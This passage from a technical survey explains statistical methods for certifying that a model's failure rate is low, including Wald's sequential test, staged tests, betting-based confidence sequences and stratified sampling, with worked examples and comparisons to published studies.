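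The natural comparison for the sequential test is the fixed plan of 628 queries with at most two failures, because the two tests have almost the same chance of passing a good model and almost the same chance of passing a bad one. An evaluator using the fixed plan can also stop early, at the third failure, because the model can no longer pass. The table includes this saving.

| True failure rate | Passes fixed plan | Passes SPRT | Average queries, fixed plan stopped at third failure | Average queries, SPRT |
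|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 294 | 247 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 38% | 477 | 484 |
| 0.2% | 87% | 89% | 603 | 496 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 98% | 624 | 415 |
| 0.01% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 628 | 334 |

For a model with a 1% failure rate, most of the reduction from 628 queries comes from stopping once the result is certain. The SPRT contributes a further 16%. It reduces queries more for good models, which need a third fewer at a 0.1% failure rate and almost half as many at 0.01%. The fixed plan runs all 628 queries on every good model in case failures occur. Under the SPRT, 72% of the tests of a 0.1% model end at query 326, and only tests in which a failure occurs run longer.

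On a clean run, the SPRT takes 27 more queries than the strict plan, which requires 299 clean queries. But it rejects a model with a 0.1% failure rate only 2% of the time, compared with 26% for the strict plan. The strict plan is a limiting case of Wald's test: if p1 is zero and the upper limit is 20, a clean run passes at query 299 and the first failure ends the test. For a model with a 1% failure rate, the test then takes 95 queries on average. The gain from sequential testing therefore comes from rejecting bad models early and tolerating a few failures from good ones.

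A lower p1 shortens a clean run but makes each failure add more queries. With an upper limit of 20, a clean run takes 302 queries at a p1 of 0.01%, and each failure adds 463. At a p1 of 0.5%, a clean run takes 595 queries, and each failure adds 138. The evaluator has to choose p1 before the test, ideally from what is known about similar models. A poor choice makes the test longer or more likely to reject a good model, but it does not weaken the certificate.

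### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that, whether the true rate is p0 or p1, an SPRT needs no more queries on average than any other test whose error probabilities at those rates are no higher. It is unusual for one test to be best in both cases, since one might expect a trade-off between passing good models quickly and rejecting bad ones quickly.

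The theorem compares an SPRT with other tests that have the same actual error rates. A test with Wald's approximate limits is therefore optimal for error rates of 5.1% and 2.3%, not the 5% and 5% the evaluator asked for. A test that used the whole 5% allowance for rejecting good models could be shorter.

The theorem also covers the average number of queries only when the true rate is exactly p0 or p1. If a model never fails, the strict plan certifies it after 299 queries, sooner than the SPRT in the example. Another test can also be faster when the true rate is between p0 and p1. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies the SPRT to the pass rates of AI agents, states the theorem only for two exact rates, and an agent's true pass rate will rarely equal either.

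### Failure rates between the two hypotheses

If the true failure rate in the worked example is about 0.39%, the effects of clean queries and failures on the log-likelihood ratio cancel out on average, so the ratio reaches a limit only by chance. The average test length peaks at about 540 queries, when the true rate is near 0.33%. That is below 628, but individual tests can be much longer. At a true rate of 0.35%, a quarter of tests continue beyond 628 queries and 7.5% are still undecided after 1,092. Wald's test has no maximum length, which makes it hard to plan how many queries it will need.

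A truncated test sets a maximum number of queries. If the test is still undecided at the maximum, the safest rule is to issue no certificate, because this can only reduce the probability of certifying a bad model. With a cap of 837 queries in the worked example, a 1% model passes 5.0% of the time and a 0.1% model passes 95.6% of the time. The cap thus brings the error rates back almost exactly to those the evaluator designed the test for. An evaluator who instead certified every undecided model with a favourable ratio would need to recalculate the error rates.

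Other designs directly reduce the average number of queries needed when the true rate lies between p0 and p1. The Kiefer-Weiss problem is to find the test that minimizes this average at the worst-case true rate. Lorden's 2-SPRT addresses it with a third rate between p0 and p1. The evaluator certifies the model once the record is, say, 20 times as probable under the middle rate as under p0, and rejects it once the record is 20 times as probable under the middle rate as under p1. The two limits converge as the test goes on, so it must end. With 0.35% as the middle rate, it ends after at most 1,104 queries, but a clean run takes 458 instead of 326. The simple cap is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who expects most models to be well below the threshold.

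Software may also influence the choice. In *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, Stepanov and Novikov (2026) surveyed the available programs and found no packaged implementation of the 2-SPRT. Most of the open programs they found for fully sequential tests take a complete list of results as input, although these tests are designed to decide after each result whether to collect another.

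### Parallel batches and staged tests

Checking the ratio after every query is impractical when each query takes minutes and the evaluator can run hundreds at once. With an upper limit of 1/alpha, the evaluator can check only after each batch and keep the guarantee, because skipping checks removes opportunities for a false certificate. The test can then stop only at the end of a batch, so with batches of 100, a clean run in the worked example passes at query 400 instead of 326.

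Another option is to send the queries in parallel but evaluate the results one by one, in an order fixed beforehand, and ignore any that come after the decision. In Stepanov and Novikov's software design, a decision is final, and later results from the same batch cannot change it. The order must not depend on which answers arrive first. If failures tend to be long responses, the early arrivals will contain disproportionately few failures and may trigger a certificate that the full record would not support. Where human labelling is the main expense, the evaluator can run the model on a large batch and have people label the outputs in sequence, which saves labels but not model runs.

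Staged tests check the results at a few planned, increasing sample sizes. The idea is as old as Wald's sequential test. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Bartky described a "multiple sampling" scheme in 1943 that took later samples only if the earlier ones were inconclusive. Two research groups have since used staged tests to verify image classifiers.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, present PROVERO, a tool that tests whether a property holds for less than a given share θ of inputs. In their experiments, the property is that a small random change to an image leads to a misclassification. The user also sets an error margin η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 - δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if the true rate is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η. It gives no guarantee for rates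 in between. A "yes" therefore certifies that the rate is at most θ + η, so an evaluator who wants to rule out rates above 1% must choose θ and η that add up to 1%.

The tool first tests whether the rate is close to zero or far above the threshold, which takes few samples. If neither test gives an answer, it halves the distance to the threshold on each side and tries again with larger samples, until only the gap between θ and θ + η remains. The maximum number of tests is known in advance, and each gets an equal share of δ, so the total error stays within δ.

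Baluta and colleagues compare PROVERO with a direct estimate of the rate, for which a standard Chernoff bound requires 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples. For a θ of 10%, an η of 0.1% and a δ of 1%, that is more than 55 million. With the same settings, PROVERO returns "no" after 4,246 samples if the true rate is 30%. In experiments, it used 27 to 687 times fewer samples than the direct estimate, depending on the settings and the size of the networks.

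These factors depend more on the baseline than on the tool. The 687-fold saving is for θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, where PROVERO took 80,424 samples on average. A fixed-sample exact binomial test can separate 0.01% from 0.11%, with both error rates at 1%, using about 10,550 samples and tolerating four failures. PROVERO needed over seven times as many because it relies on loose Chernoff bounds at every stage. Its early decisions are valuable when the true rate is far from the threshold, but an evaluator would do better to combine such stages with exact binomial calculations.

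*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses exact bounds for randomised smoothing, which certifies robustness up to a given radius if the most common answer appears in enough of the noisy samples. The standard procedure takes 100,000 samples for every image. The paper's procedure takes 100 fresh samples, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 if necessary. After each of the first three stages, it can certify the image, give up because success has become very unlikely, or continue. Each of the four Clopper-Pearson bounds uses a quarter of alpha.

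For one network and a radius of 0.25, 84.8% of the images finished after the first stage and only 1.8% reached the last. This reduced the average number of samples 34-fold. That 1.8% accounted for about 80% of the samples still used. With ensembles of ten networks, the largest reduction was 55-fold.

The results at a radius of 0.75 are more relevant to certifying that failures are rare, because the chosen answer may be missing in at most 0.13% of samples, compared with 16% at a radius of 0.25. The reduction at 0.75 was only five- to sixfold. At a quarter of the 0.1% alpha, even a run with no failures needs about 6,100 samples to establish such a rate, so the first two stages can only reject. Horváth and colleagues also observed that their first stage led only to early rejections at large radii. Like the SPRT, a staged test cannot certify a good model before reaching the zero-failure minimum.

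### Sequential tests of language models

Researchers have applied the SPRT to language models mostly for purposes other than certification. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to save computation when a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts. Instead of sampling a fixed number of answers, often 40, it stops when the leading answer appears to dominate the runner-up. This reduced the number of tokens by 64% to 89% with similar accuracy on mathematics and science questions. ConSol tests the leading answer's share among the top two, which is not a failure rate because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

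The settings also remove most of the statistical protection. Lee and colleagues set alpha to 5% but beta to almost 95%, and compare a share of 50% with one of 50.01%. Wald's formula then puts the upper limit at 1.0005, which the ratio passes as soon as one answer is three ahead. Two equally common answers would also produce a lead of three, after nine attempts on average. The bound on the actual type I error rate, alpha/(1 - beta), is almost 100%. Stopping at a lead of three may well be a sensible way to save tokens, but a certificate needs the actual error rate to be small, as well as the nominal alpha.

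*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, July 2026) proposes sequential testing for everyday decisions about models, such as whether a new version is better than the old one. It uses a group sequential test, a type common in clinical trials. The evaluator checks the result after the first 600 benchmark examples and again after every 100 more. The Pocock method applies the same significance threshold at every check, stricter than for a single test, to keep the overall error rate at the intended level. The evaluator must fix the maximum number of checks in advance.

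One study replayed the results of 206 vision-language models on a benchmark of about 14,400 examples. Stopping once the 95% confidence interval had narrowed to 2.5 points on either side of the score reduced the number of examples needed by 80%. When comparing two models, the method usually needed at least 60% fewer examples if their scores differed by more than two points, but it typically needed the full benchmark if they were within 1.2 points. A fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of the pairs, compared with 76% for the sequential test.

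One of the stopping rules used by Arviv and colleagues resembles a certificate, because it ends the evaluation once a model is clearly above or below a required score. In a search for good candidates, they discarded models below 60 points early and measured the others to within two points. Rejecting the weak models early reduced the evaluation from 50% of the full budget to 30%. But the Pocock method assumes that average scores roughly follow a normal distribution. This approximation is reasonable near 60 points but poor near a 1% failure rate, where a batch of 100 contains one failure on average. An evaluator could keep the batches and calculate the limits from the binomial distribution instead.

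Estimating a failure rate to within a narrow interval is also a different goal from deciding whether it is below a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's optstop package, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), ends sampling when a 97% Bayesian credible interval is less than five percentage points wide. In nine test settings, it removed 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials while changing the average score by 0.6 points. A five-point interval is far too wide to rule out a failure rate of 1%. When the measured rate is below 1%, the package requires an interval one fifth as wide, but it still does not limit the probability of passing a bad model. Pilditch designed this stricter rule to keep evaluations from stopping before a rare dangerous capability has appeared.

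*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) comes closest to the use discussed here, applying the SPRT to the reliability of AI agents. An agent that is 85% reliable should fail the test, and one that is 95% reliable should pass. At an alpha of 5%, the test needs about 58 sessions on average, against 184 for a fixed sample based on Hoeffding's inequality. As with PROVERO, this baseline overstates the saving, because a fixed binomial plan with both error rates at 5% needs roughly 90 to 100 sessions. The remaining saving is worthwhile when each session is a long agent run.

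The paper also warns that the guarantee holds only if the stopping rule is fixed in advance, so a team loses it by watching a dashboard and stopping when the number looks good. In an SPRT, a certificate is justified only if the test statistic crosses the upper limit. A team that runs out of budget mid-test cannot report a bound on the failure rate unless it has also computed intervals that remain valid at any stopping time.

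## Confidence sequences

An evaluator who stops an SPRT before it reaches a decision needs a bound that holds at any stopping time, which an ordinary confidence interval does not provide, as Hsu and Shekhar point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one after each query. With the stated probability, all of them contain the true failure rate.

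### Intervals that hold at every sample size

The two guarantees differ in where the "every" stands. If C<sub>n</sub> is the interval after n queries, an ordinary interval satisfies

$$\Pr(p \in C_n) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } n$$

and a confidence sequence satisfies

$$\Pr(p \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose a thousand evaluators test the same model, and each computes an ordinary 95% interval after every query. At query 300, up to about 50 of them have an interval that misses the true rate. The same is true at query 30,000, but mostly for different evaluators. As they continue, more of them have had a wrong interval at least once, until all of them have. With a 95% confidence sequence, about 50 or fewer ever have a wrong interval, however long they continue.

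*Time-Uniform, Nonparametric, Nonasymptotic Confidence Sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) shows that time-uniform coverage, which holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, is equivalent to having the stated coverage whenever the evaluator stops, even at a moment picked with hindsight. The evaluator can therefore stop early or continue after an inconclusive result. Voráček notes that a fixed-sample test allows neither. It may use 100,000 samples on a question that ten would have settled, and if 100,000 are not enough, it has already used up its allowed error.

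A confidence sequence also doesn't need a second hypothesis, such as the SPRT's p1. Even the threshold p0 can be set later, because the upper bound holds regardless of which threshold a customer or regulator asks about.

Confidence sequences go back at least to Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins in 1967, and Robbins and his collaborators developed them in the following decade. Howard and colleagues extended them to many kinds of data, with explicit bounds for finite samples. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtained much tighter intervals by treating each test as a gambling game. Ramdas (2025), in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, reports that the best current methods for auditing elections use such bets, and that Amazon and Netflix use related tests to compare versions of their products.

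### Betting against a failure rate

For each candidate failure rate m, the evaluator plays an imaginary game that starts with a wealth of 1. Before each query, the evaluator stakes a fraction q of the wealth on a failure and the rest on an acceptable output. A failure pays 1/m times the money staked on it, an acceptable output pays 1/(1 - m) times the money staked on it, and the other stake is lost. The wealth W(m) therefore changes as follows:

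$$W_n(m) = W_{n-1}(m) \times \begin{cases} q/m & \text{after a failure} \\ (1-q)/(1-m) & \text{after an acceptable output} \end{cases}$$

If the true failure rate is m, these odds are fair, and no choice of q makes money on average:

$$m \cdot \frac{q}{m} + (1-m) \cdot \frac{1-q}{1-m} = 1$$

If the true rate differs from m, the evaluator can profit by choosing q close to the true rate. For a candidate rate of 1%, setting q to 0.1% increases the wealth by 0.9% on every clean query and reduces it by 90% on every failure. If q is held constant, the wealth equals the likelihood ratio of an SPRT with p1 equal to q.

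In 1939, the mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on how often a gambler gets rich in a fair game. If the wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, then

$$\Pr\left(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

To see why, imagine gamblers who quit when their wealth reaches 20. Quitting does not change the fairness of the game, so their average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those gamblers alone would push the average above 1.

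The evaluator plays the games against all candidates on the same results and excludes a candidate once the wealth in its game reaches 1/alpha. The candidates that remain form the confidence sequence:

$$C_n = \{m : W_j(m) < 1/\alpha \text{ for all } j \le n\}$$

Alpha needs no correction for the infinite number of games, because the sequence is wrong only if it excludes the true rate, and that depends only on the game against the true rate. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth in that game ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha.

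Voráček uses the same q in every game, which makes the logarithm of the wealth a convex function of m with its minimum at the observed failure rate. The remaining candidates therefore form an interval, and a computer can find its two ends by repeated halving, so the evaluator doesn't have to run infinitely many calculations.

The wealth in each game is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 at any stopping time. To issue a certificate, the evaluator must reject every failure rate at or above p0. The smallest wealth among the games against those rates is an e-process for the hypothesis that one of them is the true rate, because this minimum can never exceed the wealth in the game against the true rate. When the observed failure rate is below p0, the smallest wealth is the one in the game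 against p0, so the evaluator needs to follow only that game. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same rule of rejecting at 1/alpha to evaluate language models.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(X - m) after each query, where X is the query's result and λ is the bet. This is the same game when results are yes or no, but it also works when X is any number between 0 and 1, such as a graded harmfulness score. The Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to graded scores.

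### A worked example at 1%

With p0 = 1% and 95% confidence, the evaluator needs a wealth of 20 in the game against 1%. Setting q to zero, which stakes everything on the absence of failures, is the fastest way to reach it. Each query without a failure then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, so it reaches 20 after 299 queries, the zero-failure minimum. But the first failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero, whatever the later results.

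A fixed q above zero survives failures, but it works well only if the true rate is near q. Howard and colleagues note that intervals built on a single alternative, as in an SPRT, also never shrink to zero width. The usual remedy is a mixture. The evaluator divides the initial wealth among many values of q and lets each share grow or shrink on its own. If a Beta(1, b) distribution determines the shares, the total wealth after n queries with k failures is

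$$W_n(m) = \frac{B(1+k,\; b+n-k)}{B(1,b)\; m^k (1-m)^{n-k}}$$

where B is the beta function. After a clean run, this simplifies to

$$W_n(m) = \frac{b}{(b+n)(1-m)^n}$$

With b = 1, the shares are uniform over all values of q from 0 to 1, and a clean run takes 984 queries to reach a wealth of 20. Only 1% of the initial wealth is on values of q below the threshold, and most of the rest is lost in the first few dozen clean queries. With b = 1,000, about 95% of the initial wealth is on values of q below 0.3%, and a clean run takes 327 queries. The table compares the two mixtures with the SPRT for a p1 of 0.1% and with fixed plans. The mixtures and the SPRT all use an upper limit of 20.

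| Failures so far | Fixed plan allowing that many | SPRT | Beta(1, 1000) mixture | Uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 | 327 | 984 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 | 625 | 1,262 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 | 878 | 1,498 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 | 1,107 | 1,712 |
| 4 | 913 | 1,353 | 1,321 | 1,912 |

*Number of queries at which the model receives a certificate. The figures for fixed plans apply only if the evaluator chose that plan in advance.*

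The Beta(1, 1000) mixture does almost as well as an SPRT designed for the right alternative. It needs about 452 queries on average to certify a model that fails 0.1% of the time, compared with about 445 for an SPRT without a lower limit. After four failures, the mixture is closer to a certificate than the SPRT, because most of its remaining weight is then on values of q closer to the observed failure rate.

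The evaluator can also compute a bound at any point. The upper bound from the Beta(1, 1000) mixture is 3.04% after 100 clean queries, 1.28% after 250, and 0.37% after 1,000. The Clopper-Pearson bounds for sample sizes fixed in advance at 100 and 1,000 are 2.95% and 0.30%. If a customer then asks for a threshold of 0.5%, the evaluator can continue the same run, which reaches that threshold after a total of 704 clean queries.

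Unlike a Bayesian prior, the Beta distribution here only determines how the evaluator bets. If it is badly wrong, the evaluator loses imaginary money and needs more queries, but a model with a failure rate of 1% or more still passes at most 5% of the time.

The Beta(1, 1000) mixture is poor at rejecting bad models because it stakes so little on failures. If a model fails on six of its first twenty prompts, the wealth in the game against 1% drops to about 0.0007, and the sequence does not yet exclude a rate of 1%. One solution is to put 10% of the initial wealth on the uniform mixture and 90% on Beta(1, 1000). After the same six failures, growth in the uniform share brings the total wealth to about 141,000. The lower end of the interval is then above 1%, and the evaluator can reject the model. This change lengthens a run with no failures only from 327 to 338 queries.

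The value of b should grow as the threshold p0 falls. At p0 = 0.1%, a Beta(1, 10000) mixture needs 3,278 clean queries, again about 9% above the zero-failure minimum of 2,995. A uniform mixture needs 12,417, more than four times the minimum.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adapt the bets to sampling without replacement, which can require fewer queries than the minimum for independent draws. Suppose the population is a list of 1,000 prompts and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If at least ten prompts lead to failures, the chance of missing all of them falls below 5% after 258 different prompts, compared with 299 independent draws. The certificate then covers only the prompts on the list.

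### Why the bet must come before the result

The fairness of each game depends on the evaluator choosing q before learning the result. If the evaluator could choose it afterwards, every bet would be a winning one. In the game against m, someone who stakes everything on the known outcome ends the first query with 1/m after a failure and 1/(1 - m) after an acceptable output. The average wealth is then

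$$m \cdot \frac{1}{m} + (1-m) \cdot \frac{1}{1-m} = 2$$

instead of 1. The same error can enter less visibly when an evaluator finishes 299 queries, computes the failure rate that fits them best and then claims to have bet on that rate all along. The average wealth under this method is about 22 even if m is the true rate, so a wealth of 20 would be no evidence at all.

Betting everything on a clean run, then switching to the results of a Beta(1, 1000) mixture after a failure, could raise the error to as much as 10%. Each strategy alone has an error of at most 5%, but the evaluator is using whichever one succeeds. An evaluator who wants both should divide the initial wealth between them, and a clean run then takes 311 queries.

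The evaluator may use earlier results to choose the next bet. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe this as building up a mixture along the way, whereas a true mixture needs its shares before the first query. Voráček bets according to a smoothed version of the failure rate so far:

$$q = \frac{k + 1/2}{n + 1}$$

where n and k count only the earlier queries and failures. The smoothing prevents ruin, since q never reaches 0 or 1. But the first bet puts half the wealth on a failure, and the second still puts a quarter on one. A clean run needs 680 queries to recover from such losses and certify a threshold of 1% at 95% confidence. An evaluator who already expects failures to be rare should build that into the first bets.

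### The price of stopping at any time

A confidence sequence has to be wider than an interval for a single sample size. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between the observed and the true failure rate keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors as n grows. An interval with a constant width in standard errors would therefore miss the true rate sooner or later. For failure rates that are not close to 0 or 1, the width of a fixed-sample interval and the best possible width of a confidence sequence are proportional to

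$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln \ln n}{n}}$$

The extra term grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that ln ln n is only about 5.2 when n is 10<sup>80</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the universe.

The ln ln n term also appears in a simpler construction, which divides alpha among ordinary intervals. Voráček computes a new interval only when the sample size has doubled and keeps the old one in between. The interval at n = 2<sup>k</sup> gets an error of alpha/(k(k + 1)), and these shares add up to alpha. Since k is proportional to ln n, the share falls only with the square of ln n, and its logarithm contributes a multiple of ln ln n. Dividing alpha among all sample sizes would make the shares shrink so fast that ln n would replace ln ln n.

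The schedule of checks matters a great deal when failures are rare. With checks at 2, 4, 8 and so on, a run with no failures certifies a failure rate below 1% only at query 1,024, partly because the early checks use up most of the allowed error before a certificate is possible. An evaluator could instead check at 368 queries with half of alpha, at 736 with a sixth and at 1,472 with a twelfth. The model would then pass with no failures at the first check, at most one at the second or at most five at the third. This schedule requires only Clopper-Pearson bounds and is almost as efficient as the mixture.

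Howard and colleagues find that their intervals can stay less than twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample intervals over five orders of magnitude in sample size. No sequence is narrowest at every sample size, so the evaluator has to choose the sample size at which it should be tightest. One of their sequences for normally distributed data extends 3.0 standard errors to each side at that sample size, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. At a sample size a hundred times larger it extends 3.6, so a poor choice widens the interval only slightly. Near a failure rate of one half, however, an interval 1.5 times as wide requires more than twice as many queries for the same precision. A clean run with a well-chosen bet requires only 9% more queries, as in the worked example.

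Ignoring the low variance of rare failures widens a confidence sequence far more than the ln ln n term does. Howard and colleagues simulated a failure rate of 1% and found that a confidence sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality was far too wide, while a beta mixture had about the right width. A normal approximation with an estimated variance gave narrower intervals, but they missed the true rate too often.

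Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a Hoeffding-type sequence to decide whether a system should answer a user at all. The system generates answers to one fixed prompt until it can show that the rate of invalid answers is below or above a limit, and it answers only in the first case. The upper bound after n answers is the observed rate plus

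$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where δ is the error level. For a limit of 1% and a δ of 5%, this requires about 32,300 answers without a failure, roughly a hundred times as many as the Beta(1, 1000) mixture. The formula also gives the check at n = 2<sup>k</sup> an error of δ/(2(k + 1)), and these shares add up to infinity instead of δ. Under unlimited sampling, the bound would eventually fail for a rate of one half. At rates near 1% it is so wide that this does not matter.

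### Savings in certifying image classifiers

Voráček tested confidence sequences on randomised smoothing, with the staged test of Horváth and colleagues as the baseline. Each method had to decide, at an error level of 0.1%, whether each CIFAR-10 image was robust at the chosen radius. The second column of the table gives the share of noisy samples that may get a different answer, which corresponds to p0.

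| Radius | Permitted share of other answers | Staged test | Doubling schedule | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 11% | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

*Average number of samples per image.*

Betting reduced the number of samples by 73%, 40% and 54%. The doubling schedule, which Voráček refined to check after every 10% increase in sample size, saved almost as many. In theory, the doubling schedule should do better for very large samples, because the width of its intervals contains ln ln n where the width of the betting intervals contains ln n, but these tests ended too early for that to matter.

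The savings varied considerably between networks. When Voráček trained the network again and repeated the experiment, betting saved 47%, 27% and 17%. Computing time fell by less than the sample count. At a radius of 2 in the first experiment, it fell 43%, from 0.30 to 0.17 seconds per image.

These savings come mostly from images far from the threshold. At a radius of 0.5, the permitted share of other answers is 31%, so a network that gives another answer in only 5% of samples is far below it. Each sample with the expected answer can multiply the wealth by up to 1/0.69, or about 1.45, and 19 such samples in a row can be enough to certify the image at an error level of 0.1%. The staged test needs at least 100 samples for any image, and 1,100 if the first stage is inconclusive.

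A language model's failure rate can be at most one percentage point below a threshold of 1%, because it cannot be less than zero. Even if the model never fails, the evaluator's betting wealth grows by only about 1% per query, so certifying the model at an error level of 0.1% takes at least 688 queries. Bad models can still be rejected early, since their failure rates can be far above the threshold. Voráček's betting rule is better suited to images, whose failure rates might lie anywhere between 0 and 1, than to models that rarely fail.

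### Certifying the most common answer

Two methods use e-processes to certify which answer a language model gives most often over repeated attempts at the same question. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, stop sampling when two e-processes have both reached 1/alpha. The first compares the leading answer with the runner-up, and the second compares it with all remaining answers combined. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, with a limit of 100 attempts and an error level of 10%, this reduced the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 74.9 attempts and left its accuracy unchanged at 62.2%. The second comparison makes certification difficult when a model gives many different rare answers. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, avoid that comparison by testing an answer chosen in advance against its strongest rival and separately bounding the probability of any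 answer that has not yet appeared. On emergency medicine questions, this certified the most common answer of Qwen3-30B in at least 98% of cases after about 12 attempts on average, while a fixed-sample test with a Bonferroni correction succeeded in only 11% even with 256 or more attempts. Both certificates concern the model's consistency, and Ota and colleagues stress that the most common answer can still be wrong.

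## Stratified sampling

Failures often concentrate in one part of a prompt distribution. A chatbot may fail more often on chemistry questions than on requests for recipes. Sequential tests and confidence sequences determine when the evaluator stops, but the designs described so far draw every prompt from the whole distribution. Stratified sampling divides the distribution into groups, called strata, and lets the evaluator choose how many prompts to draw from each.

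### The stratified estimate

Let w<sub>k</sub> be the share of the prompt distribution in stratum k, and p<sub>k</sub> the failure rate there. The overall failure rate p is the sum of w<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>. The evaluator has to know the weights w<sub>k</sub>, but this is usually cheap, because a program can sort a log of user requests into strata without running the model on them. If n<sub>k</sub> queries in stratum k produce f<sub>k</sub> failures, the estimate and its variance are

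$$\hat{p} = \sum_k w_k \frac{f_k}{n_k}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \sum_k \frac{w_k^2 \sigma_k^2}{n_k}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = p_k(1-p_k)$$

Under proportional allocation, each stratum receives its share of the n queries, so n<sub>k</sub> = nw<sub>k</sub>. The variance is then the weighted average of the σ<sub>k</sub>² divided by n. An ordinary random sample has a slightly larger variance, because the number of prompts from each stratum is left to chance:

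$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k (p_k - p)^2$$

The allocation with the smallest variance is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. One more query in stratum k lowers the variance by about w<sub>k</sub>²σ<sub>k</sub>²/n<sub>k</sub>². If this figure is higher in one stratum than in another, the evaluator gains by moving a query there. At the optimum it is the same everywhere, which gives

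$$n_k \propto w_k \sigma_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_k w_k \sigma_k\right)^2$$

When some strata have costlier queries than others, for example because they contain long conversations, the rule becomes n<sub>k</sub> ∝ w<sub>k</sub>σ<sub>k</sub>/√c<sub>k</sub>, where c<sub>k</sub> is the cost of a query in stratum k. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) gives this version and compares it with rules designed for sequential tests.

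Suppose the failure rate is 0.01% on 90% of prompts and 1% on the other 10%, so that the overall rate p is 0.109%. With 10,000 queries, proportional allocation assigns 1,000 to the riskier stratum and gives a standard error of 0.033 percentage points. Neyman allocation assigns about 5,250 to that stratum and reduces the standard error to 0.019 points. This cuts the variance to a third, so the evaluator could match the precision of proportional allocation with a third of the queries. Proportional allocation reduces the variance of an ordinary random sample by less than 1%, because almost all of the variance lies within the strata.

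The gain depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. If the failure rate were actually 0.109% in both strata, the same Neyman split would produce a variance 72% larger than that of proportional allocation.

### Why the gain vanishes on a clean run

A certificate has to rule out every combination of stratum failure rates that would put the overall rate at p0 or higher. Suppose that no stratum shows a failure. If the true rates were r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub> and so on, the probability of such a clean record would be

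$$\prod_k (1-r_k)^{n_k} \approx \exp\left(-\sum_k n_k r_k\right)$$

The combination that is hardest to rule out reaches p0 while keeping the sum in the exponent as small as possible. It therefore puts all the failures in the stratum where each query represents the most weight, meaning the one with the largest w<sub>k</sub>/n<sub>k</sub>. The upper bound after a clean run is approximately

$$U \approx \ln(1/\alpha) \cdot \max_k \frac{w_k}{n_k}$$

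For a given total n, the bound is smallest when w<sub>k</sub>/n<sub>k</sub> is the same in every stratum (proportional allocation). It then equals ln(1/alpha)/n, the same as without strata.

The exact version follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Under proportional allocation,

$$\prod_k (1-r_k)^{n w_k} \le \left(1-\sum_k w_k r_k\right)^n \le (1-p_0)^n$$

so the zero-failure minimum is enough: 299 clean queries for a p0 of 1%, split 269 to 30 in the example. Stark (2008), in *Conservative statistical post-election audits*, used the same inequality to show that auditors can sample precincts county by county and still calculate as if they had sampled the whole population with replacement. A 1956 theorem by Wassily Hoeffding extends the result to plans that tolerate a few failures, provided that the number tolerated is at least one below np0.

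No other allocation can do better. If a model fails at a rate of exactly p0 in every stratum, m queries all pass with probability (1 - p0)<sup>m</sup> however the evaluator distributes them, even if each choice of stratum depends on the results so far. The earlier proof of the zero-failure minimum therefore applies unchanged.

Neyman allocation is much worse here. Of 299 queries, it puts only 142 in the stratum that holds 90% of the weight. A model with an overall failure rate of 1% and all its failures in that stratum would have a 20% chance of passing. To reduce this to 5%, the evaluator needs 269 clean queries in the large stratum and therefore about 566 in total. A clean run also becomes unlikely, because more than half of the queries go where failures are most common. Under the Neyman plan, the model in the example has a 5% chance of a clean run, compared with 72% under the proportional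 plan.

### Between the two extremes

Neyman allocation reduces the number of queries threefold when the aim is a precise estimate, and proportional allocation is best on a clean run. Most tests lie somewhere between. Hait derives a lower bound on the average number of observations for any valid sequential test that eventually reaches the right verdict. For a certificate based on yes-or-no results, the bound is ln(1/alpha)/Γ, with

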